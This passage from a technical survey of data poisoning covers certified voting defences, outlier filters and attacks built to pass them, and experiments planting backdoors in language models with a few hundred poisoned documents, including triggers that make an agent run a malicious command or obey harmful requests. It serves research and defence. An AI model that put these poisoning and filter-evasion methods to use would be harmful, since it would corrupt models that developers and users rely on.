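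A learner that needs fewer examples should therefore withstand more poison. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on altered copies of their images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, each model then needed half as many images to reach the same accuracy, so they could train twice as many models. The vote tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned images as before, and more than three times as many on traffic signs.

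The proofs cover only simple problems. One has m equally common cases with unrelated labels, like the answers to the 50 search queries in the earlier example. A learner needs on the order of m examples before the target case is likely to appear, and the adversary needs to corrupt only the 1/m of the data that concerns that case. In another, the cases fall into clusters, and the learner only has to match each cluster with its label. For classes that form bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, Wang and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least a certain number of examples, but they did not prove that this number is enough, as the conjecture requires.

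The conjecture is too pessimistic for some problems in which honest labels conflict. Suppose 51% of honest users say that a link answers a query. A majority vote needs about 4,100 labels to be right 90% of the time, so with a million labels N/n is about 240. But the honest labels split roughly 510,000 to 490,000, so the adversary has to flip about 10,000 of them to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as opinion becomes more evenly divided. Partition and vote certifies the answer against only about 95 flips, because about 216 of the 240 groups of labels would be right and 24 wrong.

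The conjecture also applies only to targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates how much poisoning can lower overall accuracy, because the poison that causes one test case to be misclassified may not affect others.

### Measuring how much poison each model can take

The voting certificate assumes that one poisoned example can always change a model's vote, but one example usually can't do so if the model predicts the majority label among a million. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who changes only labels. It calculates how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, then finds the combination of models that would change the result with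 the fewest flips. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the leader. The usual certificate is three flips. If it takes 60 flips to change each model's vote, the adversary must change four votes with 240 flips, so the certificate rises to 239.

With one type of network on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips, while 1,000 parts gave only 173. With another type, a single model trained on all the data had some predictions certified against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas an ordinary vote of 1,000 models can certify at most 500. Splitting the data can therefore waste a stable learner's robustness. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation in which training reduces to an SVM-like problem. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips was also higher than 219, so the clearest gain is needing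 fewer models.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* treats an entire ordinary training run as one optimisation problem and solves for the worst possible poison, without taking a vote. It covers adversaries who replace whole examples. So far the method has worked only for small linear models, and each result holds for one random seed and one order of the examples.

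### Certifying that an answer is correct

A learner that answers no to everything has perfect certificates, because no poison can change its answers, but those answers can still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that guarantees correct answers under stated conditions. It outputs a label together with a corruption level η, and the label is correct as long as the true rule belongs to the concept class and the adversary has corrupted at most a share η of the training set.

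If the adversary corrupted at most a share η of the examples, the true rule contradicts at most that share. The learner considers every rule in the class that contradicts no more than a share η of the examples. If all of them give the test case the same label, that label must be correct, because the true rule is one of them. The learner reports the largest η for which these rules all agree.

Suppose that, in a training set of 1,000 examples, the best rule that answers yes to the test case contradicts 10 examples and the best rule that answers no contradicts 60. If the true answer were no, the adversary would have had to corrupt at least 60 examples. The learner therefore answers yes and reports that this is correct as long as the adversary corrupted at most 59 examples, or 5.9%. The learner can find each of these two rules without listing all the rules, by running ERM on the training set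 plus 1,001 copies of the test case with the required label, which forces ERM to return a rule that gives that label.

An adversary can't make this learner confidently wrong within the stated level, but it can lower the level until the answer is useless. Balcan and colleagues determined exactly when that is possible. If some other rule labels the test case differently and disagrees with the true rule on at most a 2η fraction of the clean training examples, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which the two rules differ, as in the lower bound for nasty noise. No learner can then be sure of the answer. If no such rule exists, their learner is always confident at level η.

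For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball, with 1% of a large training set poisoned, the learner is confident on more than 80% of cases. The same formula gives a guarantee of about 34% in 100 dimensions. Running ERM for each test case would be slow for linear classifiers, so Balcan and colleagues adapted Awasthi and colleagues' shrinking-band method to give a polynomial-time version of the learner for malicious noise and log-concave data.

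The guarantee isn't useful for very flexible classes. If a class contains rules that fit all the data but disagree on the test case, the learner has to abstain, and a large neural network can usually fit its training data while giving either answer on the test case. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) gets around this by adding a measure of complexity. Suppose the cases are numbers, with many yes examples below 50 and many no examples above it. A rule that switches once, at 50, fits them. If at most five examples are poisoned, and there are more than five yes examples on each side of 30, a rule that answers no at 30 needs at least three switches. The learner can then guarantee a yes at 30 if the true rule has fewer than three switches. The user has to decide whether a more complicated rule is plausible. The paper also gives ways to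 avoid retraining for each test case, but only for certain kinds of rule.

### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. A certificate for a single token is therefore of little use if poison could have changed an earlier one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token in turn and certify a passage at the level of its least robust token.

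The vote can also certify that poison can't produce a particular harmful output, which is often easier than proving that nothing will change. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with eight votes for "You", seven for "To" and one each for five other words. One poisoned example could switch a vote from "You" to "To" and make "To" the winner, which may be harmless. A dangerous word with no votes would need to take six from other words to win outright.

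In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test case, the certificate guaranteed that poisoning up to 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, could not switch the vote to another valid tool call. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest, made this about six times faster but reduced the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

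Guarantees for free-form text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between chatbot replies into 20 parts and used them to train another small model. With an ordinary vote, the reply was guaranteed to stay the same for about six tokens if one example was poisoned, and for half a token on average if nine were. The vote resisted a real attack better than these guarantees suggest. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preferences to make the model mention a chosen company, the attack succeeded 49% of the time with a single model and 6% of the time with the vote.

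These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining text could affect every vote. To certify pretraining in the same way, a developer would have to pretrain each voter on a separate part of the text. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, about the number that planted a backdoor in pretraining experiments in 2025, the developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on no more than a five-hundredth of the text, and would have to run all of them for every token. Even without poison, the vote would lose rare knowledge, because a fact that appears in only 20 documents can reach at most 20 of the 500 models, and the others could easily outvote them.

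## Filtering out suspicious examples in spam and sentiment classifiers

Training a single model on filtered data is a more common defence than voting and takes less computation. The learner removes the training examples that look unusual, then trains on the rest as if they were clean. Security researchers call this data sanitisation. A poisoned example similar to the honest ones supposedly can't change the model much, so a harmful one should look unusual. Klivans and colleagues proved guarantees for such filters, but only for data from certain known distributions. Operators usually don't know the distribution of their data, and how well the filter works depends on how much harm an adversary can do with examples that pass it.

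### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated the search for harmful poison as an optimisation problem with two levels. Call the clean training set C and the poison P. In the inner problem, the learner trains as usual:

ŵ(P) = the classifier with the lowest loss on C and P together.

In the outer problem, the adversary chooses P to maximize the loss of ŵ(P) on clean test cases. The poison affects this loss only through training, so to evaluate a change to P, the adversary has to work out how it would alter the trained classifier. An SVM changes smoothly with P as long as the same examples remain support vectors. This allowed Biggio and colleagues to improve a poisoned example in many small steps, retraining the SVM after each one.

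"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests its attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, with 100 training images. In the runs it illustrates, a single added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a random false label did. But the adversary in these tests knew the training set and chose the added image's label. In a spam filter the users supply the labels, so a spammer can't be sure how the messages they send will be marked.

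The learner in these tests had no filter. With a linear classifier, the damage could grow without limit as the added example moved farther from the others, so Biggio and colleagues had to cap the distance. A filter puts a similar limit on how far a real adversary can move an example.

Solving the inner problem for a neural network requires an entire training run. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that estimate the effect of poison without solving the problem in full.

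### Bounding the damage past a filter

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage any attack could do to an SVM trained on filtered data. They combined two filters. The sphere filter removes examples that are too far from the average of their class. The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

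The two-level problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with an easier one that gives an upper limit. Take any classifier w. Whatever poison passes the filter, the trained classifier's average loss on the clean examples is at most

(average loss of w on clean examples) + η/(1 − η) × (largest loss of w on any example that could pass the filter).

The factor η/(1 − η) is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. The whole expression is an upper bound on w's total loss divided by the number of clean examples. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so that classifier meets the same bound. Its loss on the clean examples alone does too, because losses are never negative. Dekel and Shamir's Theorem 1 has a similar proof, but with no filter to limit the largest loss.

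Since the limit holds for every w, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the w that makes it smallest. Suppose some w has an average loss of 0.03 on clean examples and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example that could pass the filter. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained classifier is wrong on at most 9% of the clean examples. If the filter let through examples with a loss of 5, the limit would be 1.53, which is too high to guarantee anything about the error rate.

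The bound is approximate for new cases because it assumes that the training set is large enough for training loss to resemble test loss and that the filter does not remove important clean examples.

In the first experiments, the filter used the true class averages, which the adversary couldn't influence. The classifiers held up well on two image tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart (MNIST-1-7) and telling dogs from fish (Dogfish). Even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones (η = 23%), no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%. Their upper bounds on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. On the third task, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones (η = 2.9%) raised the error from 12% to 23%.

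### Filters estimated from poisoned data

An operator doesn't know the true class averages and has to estimate them from the training set. Poisoned examples shift these estimates, which changes which examples the filter accepts. When Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the two image experiments with estimated averages, 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poison included examples that the fixed filter would have removed.

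With at most five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the adversary couldn't shift the averages enough to matter, and the bounds still showed that both image datasets were safe. The polynomial filter of Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues avoids the problem of shifted averages at higher poisoning rates because it compares the training set with a clean reference sample.

### Attacks designed to pass common filters

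*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The first two, the sphere and slab filters, used averages estimated from the poisoned data. The third removed examples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data. The fourth removed examples that didn't fit the main directions in which the data vary, and the fifth removed those far from their nearest neighbours.

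All the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried failed against these filters. They then designed new attacks to get past the filters and counted an attack as successful only if it worked against each of the five. Adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 3% to 24% for spam detection on emails from the energy company Enron, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The Enron training set had 4,137 messages, so the attack needed only about 124 poisoned ones.

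These results contradict the reasoning behind the filters. The poisoned examples could do damage without looking unusual individually or having a high loss after training. Outlier detectors are suited to independent errors, but an adversary can coordinate all its examples. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any single example can move the boundary, tended to make the damage worse, probably because the model then had more trouble fitting both the clean and poisoned examples.

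The 21-point rise in error is more than the false information in 3% of the data can explain by itself. Koh and colleagues point out that with ERM, which minimises the number of training errors, the poison would add at most η/(1 − η) to the error on the training set, or 3 points here. The SVM is more vulnerable because it minimises the hinge loss instead.

The adversary in these experiments knew the clean training set, the test set and the learner's training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the training algorithm or the loss function without adapting the attacks, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, though the other four still failed. A person reading the poisoned emails might also have noticed something odd, but the classifier received only word counts, which need not correspond to any grammatical message.

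### Why the text datasets were easier to poison

The table compares the four datasets. The separation figures come from *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which did not cover IMDB. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, measured at right angles to the classifier's boundary, divided by the typical spread within a class. The errors are those Koh and colleagues found with filters in place.

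| Dataset | Training examples | Attributes | Separation ÷ spread | Error on clean data | Error with 3 poisoned per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 6.3 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 5.1 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 1.2 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | not measured | 11.9% | 29% |

The number of attributes matters because small differences add up. Suppose each attribute of an honest example typically differs from its class average by 1 unit. Its total distance from the average is then about 28 units with 784 attributes and about 300 with 89,527. A sphere filter has to accept honest examples at that distance, so it also accepts a poisoned example that is equally far from the average in a single direction. An honest example would rarely differ by more than 3 units in that direction. Most words in a film review reveal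 little about the reviewer's opinion, and Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that such irrelevant attributes enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the classes further apart.

The separation between classes matters because it determines how many honest examples lie near the boundary. If the classes nearly touch, a small shift in the boundary misclassifies many examples. The adversary has to move the boundary further to do this when the classes are far apart, and a badly wrong boundary then has a very high loss on the clean data, which steers the learner away from it.

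A dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning even when a classifier has low error on the clean data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* reports that, without a filter, adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error on Enron by 32 percentage points, from 2.9%. On Adult, a census dataset, the error rose by only 3.2 points, from 21.5%.

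The same study also tried the sphere and slab filters on Enron, where poison raised the error to 28.8% with the filters and 34.8% without them. The filters restricted the adversary, so the distance between the class averages grew from 1% to 11% of the range open to poisoned examples. But the classes' separation relative to their spread stayed at about 1.2, because removing outliers does little to separate overlapping classes. Describing the examples with better attributes, such as those computed by a network trained on other, clean data, might help more.

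### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent filters still have trouble with poison designed to look ordinary. In malware detection, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found that sphere and slab filtering reduced the average success rate of a targeted attack from 98% to 90% with one source of labels and from 92% to 86% with another.

Much current work concerns text used to fine-tune language models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. At a threshold that would discard 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in two others, including a task of classifying the sentiment of tweets. Discarding 5% of examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones. A second filter flagged examples with a high loss after some training on the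 poisoned data. In the tweet task, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so this filter would have removed clean tweets first. Removing the examples with the lowest loss might have worked, but the operator would have had to know that this particular attack lowered the loss.

Other kinds of detector have also missed carefully made poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example, but most configurations detected no poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge and a check for unusual word frequencies stopped standard attacks, but none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the paper's own attack, even when the judge had a full description of it. In most of the paper's tests the whole fine-tuning set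 was poisoned, and the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell, so the results may not carry over to an adversary who controls only a few per cent of the data.

A clean reference set can come close to the fixed filter of 2017, but only if the operator keeps it clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five filters that compare new data with a trusted set. All five collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, which is fewer than ten examples in a set of 1,000. Filters that need no trusted examples or labels tend to throw out large amounts of clean data. The method in *SAGE* uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, which an operator may have after investigating an earlier attack.

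Checking the trained model as well as the data can catch some of what a filter misses. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter for text-summarisation data that found 90.4% of poisoned examples in ordinary tests, but only 73.8% when the attack was designed to evade it. A separate test of the trained models still flagged every poisoned model. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of trained models worked only some of the time, and less well when the unwanted behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger.

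### Tested defences and proven bounds

A filter that stops every attack in an experiment may still fail against others. When Koh and colleagues tested the loss filter on Enron, it held the error to 10% against an improved version of the 2017 attack, but their new attack raised the error to about 24%. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter, says the central difficulty is that attackers can remove whatever features a detector relies on.

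*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that many papers don't report how often the attack succeeds without the defence. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time against a filter, readers of those papers can't tell whether the filter lowered the rate from 95% or the attack was just as weak without it. The review also found that poisoning rates were often arbitrary and low, and that defences that worked on small image datasets often failed on large ones.

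The worst damage an attacker can do lies somewhere between the damage done by the strongest known attack and the proven upper bound. For MNIST-1-7 with a fixed filter and η = 23%, the worst error Steinhardt and colleagues produced was 4% and the bound was 7%, so no other attack can do much more damage there. On the text datasets the gap was wide, so the failure of one attack would have been little evidence that others would fail too. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tries to close the gap from below by searching for the worst possible attack instead of a merely good one, though so far only for a learner without a filter.

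Calculating the 2017 bound requires the clean data, which an operator under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage. The bound also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits for models trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. These limits are valid for any poisoning within the stated budget, but they may be much higher than the damage an adversary could do. A limit of 60% error could mean that the model is vulnerable, or only that the calculation is too coarse to show that it is safe.

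## Poisoned documents in the pretraining data of language models

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. Much of the text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to the training set. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter (a number that training adjusts), or about 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

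The perplexity of a text, which some filters use to find unusual examples, depends on the probabilities p_1, ..., p_n that the model assigns to the n tokens that actually occur. It is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i).

If a model gives a probability of 1/20 to each token that appears in a text, the text has a perplexity of 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

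Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed the adversary controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the training set, larger models would be harder to attack.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. They trained four model sizes, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each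 version three times.

The poisoned documents paired a trigger with random tokens to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This is a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model useless on inputs that contain the trigger. Researchers can measure its effect during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests would show up only after the developer had trained the model to refuse them.

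Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

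| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also formed at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, models at the same stage had trained on the same number of them but on very different amounts of clean text.

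Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the greater dilution of the poison and so produced this result. The extra runs with the two smallest models help to separate these two effects, because they varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model size fixed. A fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the attack.

### How the poison is spread through training

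Pretraining a model for every variation would have been too expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many points during training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through training and resumed training with poisoned documents added to the data. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, a more specific change than producing gibberish.

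Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. At lower rates, the model took longer to reach the same number.

The density of poison within a batch did matter. A model processes its training examples in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poison into each poisoned batch, they needed more poisoned examples in total to implant the backdoor. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so about 1,000 poisoned examples influence ten adjustments if they make up 10% of each poisoned batch, but only two if they make up 50%. An adversary who plants documents on the web would rarely have many in the same batch.

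Another test started from three copies of a model, saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant, all three acquired a strong backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poisoned documents, so the clean text they had already processed did not protect them.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor, but slowly. In one run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. Backdoors that all worked almost every time at first faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been arranged in the training data. One initially faded faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such cases, Souly and colleagues did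 not propose a general rule.

The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German, but this soon became rare. Poison early in training may therefore be harder to discover by accident than poison at the end. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model's scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

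### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

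They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate. Formulas fitted to the two sets of fine-tuning results imply that a training set of 100,000 examples requires only about three to five more poisoned examples than a set of 1,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

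The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on how the developer trains the model. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number from 20 to 90. Poison usually worked best when it was mixed evenly through the training set, and was mostly ineffective when it was placed entirely at the beginning. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in 161 fine-tuning runs, although no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor.

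### Why average error misses backdoors

These results may seem to conflict with the error floors for malicious and nasty noise. If an adversary controls 0.00016% of the examples, a learner with enough data and computing time can keep its overall error close to 0.00016% under malicious noise, or close to twice that under nasty noise. Yet the same share of poison gave the largest model a reliable backdoor.

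The floors concern the average error on clean cases, which almost never contain the trigger. Suppose a classifier is wrong on every case that contains the trigger and right on all others. If one clean case in a billion contains the trigger, the classifier's average error is 0.0000001%, which is 1,600 times smaller than the floor of 0.00016%. The classifier meets the guarantee even though its backdoor works every time the adversary puts the trigger into a new input.

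Poisoned documents are a tiny share of the training text, but they make up nearly all of the text that contains the trigger. In the earlier example of a targeted attack on a search engine, the adversary faced 200 honest labels for the chosen query. Here there are almost no honest examples of what should follow the trigger, and adding billions of clean tokens does not supply any. The model needs enough poisoned documents to learn the association, but the clean text provides little evidence against it. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

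The fixed number was found in ordinary training and need not hold for every learner. Partition and vote, for example, could withstand more poisoned documents as the training set grew, in line with the lethal dose conjecture.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a much simpler system exactly in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* Their data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each label. The adversary takes a share η of the points in one cloud, moves each a distance α in a fixed direction, and changes its label. The distance α is the trigger's strength, and a larger α makes the trigger easier to notice. They compared a linear classifier with a model that can also learn a feature equal to the square of a point's position along the trigger direction.

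The linear classifier tilts its boundary by an amount proportional to ηα. The trigger also moves a test point by a distance α, so its total effect on the point's score is proportional to ηα². With one hundredth as many poisoned examples, the adversary needs a trigger ten times as strong to have the same effect. For the model that learns the squared feature, the effect is proportional to ηα⁴, so the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Among neural networks trained on images of digits, clothing and other objects, those that adapted their features also needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate tested.

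In both models that Seddik and Seddik solved, the accuracy on clean cases changes only in proportion to η², the square of the poisoning rate. The poison shifts the boundary towards one cloud and away from the other, so to a first approximation the extra errors in one are offset by fewer errors in the other. A poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore changes the accuracy by on the order of one in a million.

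This theory makes the fixed number less surprising but does not predict it. If the training set grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger still has to become about twice as strong, compared with 4.5 times as strong for the linear classifier. It is also unclear how to measure a trigger's strength in text, where a model may easily tell a rare sequence of tokens apart from everything else.

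### Behaviours that need more poison

The models that Souly and colleagues pretrained learned only to produce gibberish, and the Pythia models only to switch languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these behaviours were too simple, and the models too small, to support a firm conclusion about whether 250 documents could teach the largest current models to steal data. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, although developers often use far more. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison and whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic later training.

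Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The attack counted as successful on a request if the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

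With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in the five runs, which covered all three model sizes. Some runs with far more poison worked, but erratically. With 50,000 poisoned documents and one type of trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The smallest model had the highest share of poison in its training text, so neither the number of documents nor their share explains these figures. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs can be large. Three runs of the largest model with this type of trigger, in which poison made up 0.1% of the text, gave success rates between 3.8% and 20%.

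These results don't show how much poison is needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining alone. For the runs with 250 documents, Hu and colleagues reported success rates only after later training on clean data, so a backdoor might have formed and then disappeared. In their main experiments, they also tested the models straight after pretraining, but success rates were mostly low because the models had not yet learned the chat format. The results do show that 250 documents are too few to plant some behaviours in a finished agent.

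Performance on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning, even when the attack worked. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. With the more effective type of trigger, the finished agents of that size ran the malicious command on 92.7% of requests.

The number of poisoned examples may matter less when the adversary wants to change a model's behaviour in general, without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses comments in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the adversary's choice 55.3% of the time. Poison raised this by 3 percentage points when it made up 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%.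 But the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share of the data, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of the number and the share of poisoned examples more directly, for a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a favourable view of some person, country or religion. In this attack, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, and the paper concludes that the share matters. The comparison would be more convincing if it also included runs with the same number of poisoned examples and different amounts of clean data, since 2,000 may already have been enough for the full effect.

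A reader of their post suggested that ordinary examples counteract poison meant to change a model's behaviour broadly, but not poison whose effect depends on a rare trigger. The fine-tuning tests on Llama fit this explanation. In those tests the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless instructions grew. Those instructions had little bearing on whether the model should obey a harmful request. A stricter test would hold the number of poisoned examples constant and add more refusals, including refusals of requests that contain the trigger.

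### How poison affects general quality

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much poisoned text harms a model on ordinary inputs. It compares poisoned and clean models of the same design, trained for the same time, with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The poisoned examples contained a trigger followed by either random text or French, but the tests used only clean text. The poisoning rates were higher than in most backdoor research because the aim was to measure overall damage.

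They measured the relative increase in perplexity,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%. Over the range tested, Δ was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoning rate,

Δ ≈ C·η^a,

where a was usually not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training and differed between model sizes.

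The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Reducing η by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a = 2, 100 if a = 1, and only 10 if a = 1/2.

### Why smooth models predict the square

Consider a model with a single parameter w, and suppose that its loss on clean data is hw²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The number h is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. Poisoned examples add a loss of gw, which favours negative values of w. With a share η of poison, the total loss is

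(1 − η)·hw²/2 + ηgw.

For small η, this is lowest near w = −ηg/h, so the parameter moves by an amount proportional to η. The clean loss then rises by

h(ηg/h)²/2 = η²g²/(2h).

Doubling the poison moves the parameter twice as far and raises the clean loss by four times as much. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small displacement raises it very little.

Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for models with any number of parameters, provided that the loss is analytic (a power series describes it near the minimum) and curves upward in every direction at the minimum. A power series contains only whole-number powers of η, and the first power drops out because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the leading term is the square. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a small relative increase in perplexity nearly equals the increase in loss and follows the same law.

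A real training run usually stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum. The loss is not flat at that point, so a term proportional to η can appear. Stopping early could therefore explain an exponent of 1, but it does not by itself explain a fractional exponent.

### How heavy-tailed data can produce a fraction

Halder and colleagues found that one way to obtain a fractional exponent is to combine heavy-tailed data with a limit on extreme values. In heavy-tailed data, very large values are rare but common enough to affect the average. For example, if the probability that a value exceeds u is u^(−q), with q = 2, one value in 100 is above 10 and one in 10,000 is above 100.

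A learner that wants to estimate the average from partly poisoned data can limit the damage by replacing every value above some cap K with K. The cap causes two errors:

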